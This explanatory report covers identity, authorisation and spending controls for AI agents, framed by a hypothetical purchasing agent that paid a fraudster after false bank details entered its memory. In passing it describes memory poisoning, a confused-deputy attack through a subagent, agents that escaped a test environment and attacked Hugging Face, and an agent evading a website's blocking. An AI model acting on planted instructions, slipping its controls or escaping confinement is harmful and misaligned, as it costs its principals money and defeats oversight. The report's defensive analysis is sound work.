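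The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a talk by co-author Ryan Galluzzo scheduled for November 10, 2026 (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). One came from SpruceID, a digital identity company, which told NIST it had experience with identity systems that firms could adapt for agents. NIST has since published two blog posts, the August one on bad habits and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. In September it finalised guidance on protecting access tokens from attackers (NIST, 2026). That guidance applies to cloud systems generally, but Booth and colleagues had already named the draft as one they would use for agents.

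The project was still at an early stage in November. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence" where the concept paper had "AI". The page offers a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and NCCoE accepts feedback with no fixed deadline. A draft project description is due next. NIST plans to produce a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratories from commercial technology. Firms can use SPIFFE, OpenID Connect and SCIM today, but they can't yet copy a complete, NIST-tested design for agents.

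### When the key is valid and the agent is wrong

Authentication would not have stopped any of the four payments to the fraudster. The purchasing agent belonged to the wholesaler, had a valid credential, and was doing its normal job with false information. Websites that deal with other people's agents have the same problem. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the identity systems now being built for the web can tell a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in.

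A valid credential can make an investigation harder. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on the government guidance, describes how a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments or change contracts while the audit logs look normal.

A credential also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission, but not whether anyone validly granted the authority behind it. Amadi's name in the directory means that she answers for the agent inside the firm, but it doesn't mean that she, or even the wholesaler, must bear the loss.

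Keys can also be stolen. According to NIST's August post, people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) reduces this risk by tying a token to a private key. Each request must carry a new signature from that key, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it.

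This doesn't help if the thief copies the private key as well, for example by cloning the agent's entire disk. A payment system might detect two network addresses or an unusual number of orders, but the signatures from both copies would be valid.

Hardware binding addresses cloning by keeping the private key inside a security chip. The chip computes signatures but never releases the key, so a copy of the agent on another machine can't sign as the original. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that without hardware binding nobody can enforce a rule of one instance per identity. Even with it, an attacker who controls the original machine can use the chip to sign, and two copies on that machine may be able to share it. Hardware binding also makes the agent harder to move, because the new machine needs its own key and the firm has to enrol the agent again. The extra work seems justified for an agent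 that can send $50,000 at a time, but probably not for one that sorts email.

Attestation adds evidence about the software. When a program starts, trusted hardware can record a digital fingerprint of its code and sign it. The identity service issues a credential only if the fingerprint matches the version the firm approved. S2i2's summary of the government guidance also includes the idea that agents should be able to prove they are running expected, unmodified code. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software limits on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring. Blycha and colleagues add that the platform can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its confined environment.

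Attestation could have alerted the wholesaler to a tampered program, and to an unannounced change of model if the model ran on hardware that produced such evidence. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, the wholesaler can verify only the software on its side of the connection, unless the developer also supplies attestations. Attestation would not have caught the false bank details in the memory store, because the store's contents are supposed to change every day and there is no approved fingerprint to compare them with.

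## When must an agent identify itself to outsiders?

The wholesaler's own systems can look up PA-0417 in the firm's directory, but a supplier, website or bank can't. An outsider may want to know whether it is dealing with software, which agent it is, or who is behind it, and an agent can reveal one of these facts without the others. Governments ask for this information through disclosure laws and public registers. Private gatekeepers, such as online shops and payment networks, can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't identify itself. As of December 2026, no general law in China, the European Union or the United States requires every AI agent to register.

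### China's identity codes

China has gone furthest towards a public register. On May 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two economic agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. Under the Opinions, officials are to "explore" registration platforms where people could search for agents and check what each one can do. The platforms would record each agent's developer, deployment method, protocols and compliance certificates.

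In June, the State Administration for Market Regulation then released a national technical standard in seven parts, GB/Z 185-2026, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). The standard covers overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery of other agents, interaction between agents, and tool use. By July 23, the organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

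Yicai describes the code as a unique, traceable "digital identity card". The code is probably a number for looking up a record stored elsewhere, because the description of an agent's abilities has its own standard. The best guide to that record's likely contents is the Opinions' list, which omits the principal. An outsider who looked up the wholesaler's agent might therefore find the company that built it but not the wholesaler.

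The standards are voluntary. In China's numbering system, the prefix GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. Cao cites state television's description of a unified identity framework for all AI agents, but this describes the framework's intended scope and doesn't require anyone to join.

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the Opinions guidelines and gives no date on which any duty begins, so it doesn't support the claim in some commentary that they became enforceable on July 15, 2026. The passages on registration contain no deadline for companies and no penalty. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to allow and to impose filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations" and standards, so the legal force would have to come from those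 rules. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

This could change, because the Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. Even without a new law, a large platform or state-owned customer could require a code as a condition of doing business.

### The EU's duty to tell people

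Article 50 of the EU AI Act has a narrower requirement. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, clearly and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems used to detect crime. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date Article 50 starts to apply.

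The article also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

If the wholesaler's agent operated in the EU and emailed a supplier's sales clerk to negotiate a price, the clerk would have a right to know that the emails came from AI. If the agent instead sent an order to the supplier's ordering software, there would be no person to inform. The duty to inform people falls on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the agent. A wholesaler that built its own agent and used it under its own name could also count as the provider.

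The agent could comply with Article 50 just by stating that it is an AI system. The article doesn't require it to name its principal, carry a unique number or prove that it has authority to buy anything.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act would require much more, but only of agents that act for users on large online platforms. Warner published a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill on July 21. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and its record lists no other sponsor (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's (2026) description of the introduced bill closely matches the draft.

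The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would give users of platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers a right to appoint a "custodial user agent", software they have expressly authorised to act on the platform within set limits. It would cover the wholesaler's purchases only if a supplier sold through such a platform.

A company that offers these agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, before its agents could use a platform's interface. The registry would list providers, so it wouldn't by itself distinguish one agent from another. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) calls it a registry for "trusted AI agents", but the FTC could let a provider register by attesting to its own compliance. The FTC or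 an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A certificate would create a presumption that the provider complies, which others could rebut with evidence.

The agent would owe its user several duties:

- It must protect the user's data, and may not use that data for advertising, profiling or sale.
- It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
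- It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

No contract or consent form could waive these duties. They fall on the agent, which can't pay a fine, so the draft also requires the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance. For the purpose of fines, the draft attributes a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider but doesn't mention single violations, so it is unclear whether a provider could be fined for one costly mistake. The FTC could, however, remove a provider from the register because one of its agents broke a duty.

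Users would have to be able to revoke authorisation. The FTC would write rules to let platforms verify that a request comes on behalf of a user, to let users withdraw permission easily, and to make sure platforms learn of the withdrawal promptly. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only if the user had expressly and specifically allowed it, and the second agent would then owe the same duties. Under a rule like this, the wholesaler would have had to approve the rented subagent separately.

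In return, platforms would have to give registered agents access to an interface on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and the version for competing agents would have to be equivalent to the one the platforms' own agents use. Platforms could charge for heavy use and set security standards, which they would have to file with the FTC. A platform that turned an agent away on security grounds would have to tell the FTC and the provider why. The provider would have a provisional 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. Platforms could also refuse agents from unregistered providers, agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and agents whose users have withdrawn consent.

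The bill's timetable looks optimistic. NIST would have 180 days to identify or write standards for revocable delegation and for verifying agents' identities, but its existing project on agent identity was still at an early stage after nine months. The FTC is another weak point. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents* relays an analyst's concern that the FTC is less independent than the bill seems to assume, because the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of independent agencies. A regulator that decides which companies' agents may enter the largest online markets would be an obvious target for political pressure.

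Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill doesn't allocate losses when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. The draft would instead set up a group of agencies to propose ways to protect businesses from agents that act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". That phrase fairly describes what happened to the wholesaler, but the group could only make proposals.

### Can a website exclude a user's agent?

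*Amazon v. Perplexity* tested whether a website can use existing US law to keep out an agent that a customer has chosen. Perplexity, an AI startup, released the Comet web browser in 2025. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit the company's agents in its store, and it repeated this afterwards.

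The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a short piece of text that browsers use to identify themselves to websites. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would have shown when the Assistant was active and let Amazon block it. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

How Comet works turned out to matter a great deal. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, then makes the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

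Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found that the Assistant probably entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to address how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

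*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) concentrated on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" covers people and companies. The Assistant is neither, so the court treated it as a tool. Perplexity didn't communicate with Amazon's servers directly, so it was the user who had gained access, with the Assistant's help.

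Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures, a social media company, liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Power's users had agreed to the messages. Smith distinguished the case partly because the court in 2016 had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether it had permission.

Amazon had a reasonable argument that Perplexity was more than a toolmaker, since Perplexity's servers determined how to carry out the user's request. The ruling might not protect an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers and contacts the shop from there. Shumaker, another law firm, notes that the court left open whether different facts could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to have gained entry itself. The court also did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under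 tort law or other theories.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling sent the case back to the district court, which has yet to decide it.

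So a website in the Ninth Circuit probably can't use the CFAA against the maker of an agent that works like Comet. The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to let the Assistant in, and Amazon can still try to detect and block it, but this is difficult when the agent uses the customer's own browser and account without identifying itself. Warner's bill would only partly solve this problem, because a right to refuse unregistered agents is of little use to a platform that can't tell them from customers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill assumes agents will use a separate access route and does not address agents that control a user's browser.

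### How a payment scheme proves that the customer approved

A shop may care less about which software placed an order than about whether the customer will later deny having approved it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, deals with this through signed records called mandates. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy an office chair:

1. The agent sends the request to the shop. The shop returns a cart with the exact chair, price and delivery terms, and signs it, so that nobody can change the terms without invalidating the signature.
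2. The customer sees the cart on a phone and approves it with a fingerprint or PIN. The phone signs the approval with a private key held in its hardware. The result is a cart mandate, which ties the customer's approval to that chair at that price.
3. A separate payment mandate goes to the payment network and the customer's bank. It is linked to the purchase and shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.
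4. The companies handling the payment check the signatures before they approve it. If the customer later disputes the purchase, the shop can produce the signed cart.

If the agent will make a purchase while the customer is away, the customer signs an intent mandate in advance that sets out what the agent may buy, under what conditions and until when. The shop can still ask the customer to confirm if it isn't sure that an item fits the mandate.

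The customer's signature is strong proof that they approved a specific cart, though it can't show that they read the cart before approving it with a thumbprint. The proof is weaker when the customer gives permission in advance, because they approve a description and the agent picks the item. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The signature would prove that the user gave the instruction, but not that the room was what they meant.

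The first version of the protocol was mainly for card purchases, whereas the wholesaler's agent paid by bank transfer. The same method could work for transfers, but its value would depend on what the wholesaler signed. If Ruth Amadi had signed a mandate that included the supplier's correct account number, a payment to any other account would have failed the check. If the mandate had given only the supplier's name and a $50,000 limit, and the agent had filled in the account number from memory, each payment to the fraudster would have come with valid proof that the wholesaler had approved it.

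### Should agents have to register?

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) argue for a broader ID system, mainly because someone harmed by an untraceable agent has nobody to hold responsible. They draw on an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. They cite a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which investigators eventually traced to OpenAI's agents. A criminal who hides behind an agent, or an agent with no human principal, might be much harder to trace.

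They want requirements to depend on the risk, as they do for people, who need ID to open a bank account but not to buy something with cash. The wholesaler's agent might face demands like these:

| Action | What the agent would have to show |
|---|---|
| Reading a supplier's public price list | Nothing |
| Ordering $200 of packing tape | That it has a registered identifier |
| Paying a $45,000 invoice | The identifier and proof of authority to make the payment |
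| Opening a bank account or renting AI chips | All of this, plus the principal's identity and the model the agent uses |

This is more sensible than a single rule for all agents, since most of what agents do online is harmless and checking all of it would be expensive. But it wouldn't have prevented the wholesaler's loss, because the agent would have passed the check for a $45,000 payment.

Surveillance is the most serious objection to requiring agents to identify themselves. A personal agent may book medical appointments, buy political books and arrange a user's travel. If it showed the same identification number everywhere, anyone who collected the records could reconstruct much of the user's life. A register that approved agents only after inspecting their instructions and memory would be worse, because the inspectors would learn what the user had told the agent.

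Hadfield and colleagues propose pseudonymous identifiers in reply. The agent registers its principal with a third party and receives an identifier that doesn't reveal the principal. The identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing sign-in systems means each website sees a different one, so two shops can't compare records and discover that they share a customer. A shop could ignore identity, check only that an identifier exists, or ask the registry for particular facts, such as the agent's authority to spend. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after the agent causes harm.

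This protects users from shops much better than it protects them from the registry, or from a government that can force the registry to open its files. If a shop contacts the registry for every sale, the registry also learns which shops the agent has used. Signed certificates that a shop can check without contacting the registry would reduce this problem. Another option is to require registration only of agents that act for businesses and governments, and to leave personal agents tied to their users' ordinary accounts. The wholesaler would then register its purchasing agent, but Amadi wouldn't have to register the one that books her holidays.

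People who don't use agents could also lose some privacy. A website that wants to apply special rules to agents may ask everyone else to prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, and it is another reason to limit checks to a few risky actions.

Registration could also favour large companies. Self-attestation would be cheap, but under Warner's draft even people who run an agent only for personal use would count as providers and have to register before using a platform's interface. Certification would be optional, but small developers might have to pay for periodic assessments if platforms or customers came to expect it. To limit these burdens, the draft would require platforms' fees to be proportionate to their costs and risks, and would let providers challenge the fees at the FTC. It would be better to exempt people who run their own agents and to publish free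 software that small developers could use to meet the standard.

Incompatible national systems would also raise costs. A provider that sold agents in both China and the United States might need a Chinese identity code and an FTC registration, each backed by different records. Geopolitechs warns that completely incompatible systems could divide AI agents along national lines, much as the internet has begun to fragment. It suggests that countries could at least agree on basic rules for security protocols, logs and permissions. There are some signs of cooperation. Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation group that works on common agent standards, and Yicai reports that the Chinese standards are available in English, with Russian and Arabic versions planned. Translation makes it easier for foreign firms to adopt the Chinese system, but an American bank might still refuse a Chinese code.

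The hardest problem is that anyone can download an open-weight model, build an agent around it and never register, so a register will mostly contain agents whose owners are willing to be found. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. An attacker of that kind has no reason to present a valid ID.

Supporters can reply that a register can be useful even if it doesn't include every agent. If banks, chip rental companies and laboratories that make biological material refused unidentified agents, an unregistered agent could still browse and write but would find it harder to do serious damage. Hadfield and colleagues concede that strict controls on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks or way to reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train models to refuse cryptocurrency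 transactions unless a human has explicitly authorised them, but someone who controls an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

The reply also assumes that a gatekeeper can tell when it is dealing with an agent. This can be hard, as it was with Comet, whose requests came from the customer's own browser. A bank could require a person to appear on camera before opening an account, which would stop many unidentified agents at some inconvenience to customers. But an online shop that required this for every order would lose customers to shops that didn't.

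## How are an agent's access and spending limited?

After the accounting software verifies that a request comes from PA-0417, the wholesaler's purchasing agent, it checks authorisation rules to determine whether to carry out the request. A complete rule specifies who may do what, to which resource and for how long. For example, a rule might allow PA-0417 to read invoices in the accounting software until Friday. If a firm leaves out the time limit, the agent accumulates permissions as it moves from one job to the next.

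A spending limit is more reliable when the payment system enforces it than when it is only written in the agent's instructions. The payment system applies the limit whatever the model outputs, but the model can misread an instruction such as "never pay more than $50,000", lose track of it during a long task, or follow a fraudster's text instead. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that firms block a forbidden tool with access controls rather than ask the agent not to use it.

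### What an OAuth token carries

OAuth puts a grant of permission into an access token. Booth and colleagues note that Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth as its main method of authorising agents. A token that lets the wholesaler's agent pay one invoice might contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The wholesaler's authorisation server | The accounting software rejects tokens from anyone else |
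| Subject | PA-0417 | The log shows which agent had the permission |
| Audience | Accounting software | The token doesn't work at the stock database |
| Scope | Read invoices, create payments | The agent can't add a supplier |
| Payment details | Up to $12,000, to one stated account number | The agent can't pay more, or pay anyone else |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after issue | A thief has little time to use a stolen token |

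The agent's software proves its identity to the authorisation server, the program that issues tokens, and requests permission to make the payment. If the firm's policy allows the payment, the server signs and returns a token, which the agent's software attaches to its payment request. The accounting software then checks the token's signature, audience and expiry time, and whether it allows the payment.

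Specifying payment details in OAuth requires an extension called Rich Authorization Requests. A basic scope is a label, such as "create payments", with no amount or payee, so a firm that uses basic scopes has to keep its spending limits in the accounting software.

### Passing on a smaller grant

When the orchestrator wants a subagent to check whether the goods on an invoice have arrived, it can use token exchange, another OAuth extension. It sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one that names the subagent and allows it only to read delivery records. This is safer than handing over its own token, which would let the subagent make payments too. The new token can also list the agents earlier in the chain, so the delivery system can log that the subagent was working for PA-0417.

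The rule for each link is that a subagent's permissions should lie within the intersection of its parent's permissions and the task's needs:

*P*(subagent) ⊆ *P*(parent) ∩ *N*(task)

If the orchestrator may read stock levels, read delivery records and make payments, and the task requires delivery records and a courier's tracking data, the subagent gets access only to the delivery records, the only item on both lists. It can't make payments, because the task doesn't require them. The orchestrator can't pass on access to the tracking data because it has none, so someone with authority over that data has to grant it separately. Applying this rule at every link prevents permissions from growing as the chain gets longer.

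IMDA says the person at the top of the chain shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have. If Ruth Amadi, the agent's sponsor, can't open the payroll files, an agent acting on her authority shouldn't be able to either. IMDA also says authorisations should generally be non-transferable. Token exchange is compatible with this because the subagent receives its own token and the parent keeps the original.

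The intersection rule doesn't limit total spending. An orchestrator with a $50,000 budget could give each of four subagents a $50,000 limit, and no subagent would exceed its parent's limit, but together they could spend $200,000. The firm has to divide the budget among the subagents or count all their spending against one total. The same goes for computing time.

If the orchestrator decides what a task needs, an attacker who fools it can make it request far too much. Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful about AI managers. In the AI-run companies they propose, a managing AI would grant limited, fine-grained permissions to subordinate AIs, and would choose carefully because a mistake could deprive the company of the money and computing power it needs. The wholesaler's orchestrator has no such stake. The authorisation server should therefore keep a list of the most each subagent may ever receive,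 and refuse anything beyond it.

### Where chains go wrong

Shared accounts are the simplest way to break the rule. If all five of the wholesaler's agents log in to the stock database as "purchasing", the database can't apply a tighter limit to one of them, and each agent has every permission that any of them needs. Firms whose agents share a key have the same problem.

An agent that works for several people can cause similar trouble when it uses its own account. Suppose it reads supplier contracts for Amadi and later uses them to answer a question from a warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see them. Booth and colleagues ask how a firm should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the combined answer. As a precaution, the firm can have the agent fetch the data for each question with the permissions of the person asking,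 so two employees will sometimes get different answers to the same question.

Grants can also be too broad from the start. IMDA observes that current authorisation systems typically use scopes fixed in advance, while agents may need permissions that change with the task. The person who sets up the agent has to guess which permissions it will need, and granting too many causes fewer complaints than granting too few and stopping the agent halfway through an order.

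Even narrow grants fail if someone tricks a trusted agent into using its access on their behalf. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. The wholesaler's rented subagent can't make payments, but it can send messages to the orchestrator, which can. If an attacker gets the subagent to report that a supplier has changed banks and needs its money today, the orchestrator may pay. Every token would still be valid and suitably narrow, because the attacker only needed to send a false message up the chain, without changing any agent's permissions.

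Restricting what agents can send each other is a partial defence. IMDA suggests fixed data formats rather than free text. If the rented subagent can return only a price, a quantity and a delivery date, it cannot pass on an instruction about bank accounts. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping how untrusted data can move through the system. The map would show the wholesaler that text from a supplier's document can end up in a payment request, and that the path between them needs a check.

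### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. They had compromised an engineer's computer by inviting him to a fake job interview and giving him a coding test that contained malware. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 20 they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers at the exchange. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies.

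Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack. He attributes the rest to familiar methods and weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. His reading seems fair, but neither he nor Constantin describes what the tool had access to, so it is unclear whether tighter limits on it would have stopped the attackers or led them to use another route.

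*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. The speed of the theft is also a warning to firms that rely on employees to watch their agents. When a script can move a large sum in four minutes, nobody can read an alert, work out what is happening and get a transfer stopped in time. An automatic cap on outgoing transfers can act fast enough, provided the attacker can't change the cap.

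### What Singapore asks of firms

Singapore launched its framework on January 22, 2026, according to the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

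The framework asks firms to limit risks before deployment, make people accountable, add technical controls and prepare the agent's users. On access and approval, its main recommendations are:

- Give each agent only the tools and data its task needs, for a limited time or a single session, with a defined way to ask for more.
- Record who delegated which authority to the agent.
- Require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible acts, and for unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work.
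- Refuse an action by default if the approver can't be reached or no approval policy covers it.
- Test the limits before deployment, for example by attempting forbidden actions.

IMDA also advises firms to ask vendors for narrowly scoped keys, separate identity tokens for each agent, and logs of the tools an agent has used. If the vendor of the wholesaler's rented subagent can't supply these, the wholesaler should give the subagent less access or replace it. The drug company MSD, one of the framework's case studies, by default confines an agent built into a vendor's software to that vendor's platform. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents inside their own products and may not have tested how they behave when they access other companies' products.

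These are recommendations with company examples, and IMDA doesn't set a spending limit or say how long a permission should last. That flexibility is reasonable for a document that covers both banks and chat assistants, but it also lets a firm follow the framework and still choose a limit as weak as the wholesaler's.

### Which acts need a person?

China's Opinions of May 2026 sort decisions into those that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make by itself. In Geopolitechs' translation, users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and to overrule them. The Opinions don't list which decisions belong in which group, so each firm or sector regulator has to decide.

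Dayos, a company that sells office automation software, set limits for its own IT help desk agent by type of request. According to its case study in the Singapore framework, Dayos scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

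The scoring is sensible, but an action rated as reversible can have permanent effects. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible and has a reviewer check a sample biweekly. If an impostor obtained a reset, the firm could change the password again, but it couldn't take back files the impostor had already copied.

The wholesaler might sort its agent's work like this:

| Left to the agent | Needs approval | Reserved for people |
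|---|---|---|
| Reading stock levels and price lists | Any order over $50,000 | Changing a supplier's bank details |
| Asking suppliers for quotes | The first payment to a new account | Raising the agent's limits |
| Routine orders from approved suppliers | Using another outside subagent | Signing a long-term supply contract |

IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible acts that may need approval. If this meant asking a person about every invoice, the checks would probably get worse. If the agent placed 60 orders a day and a proper check took five minutes, Amadi would spend five hours a day on approvals and would soon start to skim. If she had to approve only the cases in the middle column, she might see two or three a day and have time to phone the supplier.

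Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for permission less often by letting some approvals last. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy asks again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has already approved that type of command. It also explains complicated commands in plain language so that users have some idea of what they are approving. Permanent approval is convenient for a programmer who runs the same test all day, but it is unsuitable for an agent that pays suppliers, because the approval can outlast the circumstances that justified it.

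IMDA suggests detecting approval fatigue by measuring the share of requests that reviewers reject or change and the time they take to decide. If reviewers reject or change few requests and decide very quickly, they may have stopped reading them. But a low rejection rate could also mean that the agent is usually right. IMDA gives no threshold for either measurement, and the Dayos and Tencent case studies do not report how many mistakes their reviewers caught. A firm could get better evidence by adding a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue and counting how many of them reviewers approve.

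### Budgets for money, computing power and time

An agent can do expensive damage without seeing any secret data, so it also needs limits on what it can use up. The wholesaler might set these:

| Resource | Possible limit | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $50,000 per order, and $100,000 a month to any new account | Payments that are small individually but large together |
| Computing power | $150 of model use a day | An agent repeating a failed task |
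| Subagents | Four at once, with no power to create more | A swarm that nobody approved |
| Running time | Payments only from 7am to 7pm on working days | Transfers when nobody is there to notice |

Geopolitechs describes a disagreement over how far such limits can be trusted. Many Chinese experts think catastrophic scenarios for AI agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and access controls, and can shut the system down. Many US experts worry that an agent could get around its limits or acquire resources elsewhere.

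Which side is right about a particular agent depends partly on what it can buy. A quota on the wholesaler's own servers doesn't cap the agent's computing power if the agent can use the purchasing budget to rent more from a cloud company. The firm would need to restrict what the agent can buy as well as how much it can spend.

A separate account with a small balance can limit losses even if nobody has predicted what will go wrong. In August 2026, Binance let customers connect AI agents such as ChatGPT and Claude to trade on their accounts. According to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident monitor, the service had no built-in limit on losses, so customers had to set their own limits through subaccounts. A post on the website of MEXC, another exchange, describes a different Binance product that keeps the agent's money apart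 from the customer's main account and does not let the agent withdraw it. The withdrawal ban would stop a hijacked agent from sending the money to a thief, but the agent could still lose it all through bad trades.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses tighter controls for an agent that runs its payroll, according to its case study in the Singapore framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director signs a credential that states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

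The agent works with reference codes and never sees employees' bank account numbers, which are held in the secure hardware. Someone who tricks the agent therefore can't get it to reveal an account number. The case study comes from the company that provides the technology, and payroll is unusually predictable, with mostly the same payees and similar sums every month. Still, a purchasing department could also separate payment instructions from account details without buying special hardware.

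### How different limits would have treated the four payments

The table applies the agent's actual limit and two alternatives to its four payments of $45,000, assuming the payment system identifies payees by account number.

| Payment | Total sent if it goes through | $50,000 per order | $100,000 a month per new payee | Approval before the first payment to a new account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $45,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Held |
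| Second | $90,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Held |
| Third | $135,000 | Allowed | Blocked | Held |
| Fourth | $180,000 | Allowed | Blocked | Held |
| Loss | | $180,000 | $90,000 | Nothing, if the approver discovers the fraud |

The monthly limit would have halved the loss. It would have blocked the third payment, and because the total sent would then have stayed at $90,000, it would have blocked the fourth as well.

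But the limit works only if the system treats the fraudster's account as a new payee. The supplier was established, and only the account number was new. If the payment system had identified payees by name, it would have treated all four payments as routine. The system should also keep treating an account as new for some time after the first payment, perhaps three months. Otherwise, a fraudster could have one small invoice paid and then submit the large ones.

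If the agent submitted all four payments at once and the system counted only completed payments toward the limit, all four would pass because none had gone through yet. The system needs to count each amount as soon as it accepts the request. It should also have a combined limit for all new accounts, since a fraudster with four accounts could collect $45,000 in each.

Approval before the first payment could have saved the whole $180,000, but only if Amadi had checked the account number against a source outside the agent's memory.

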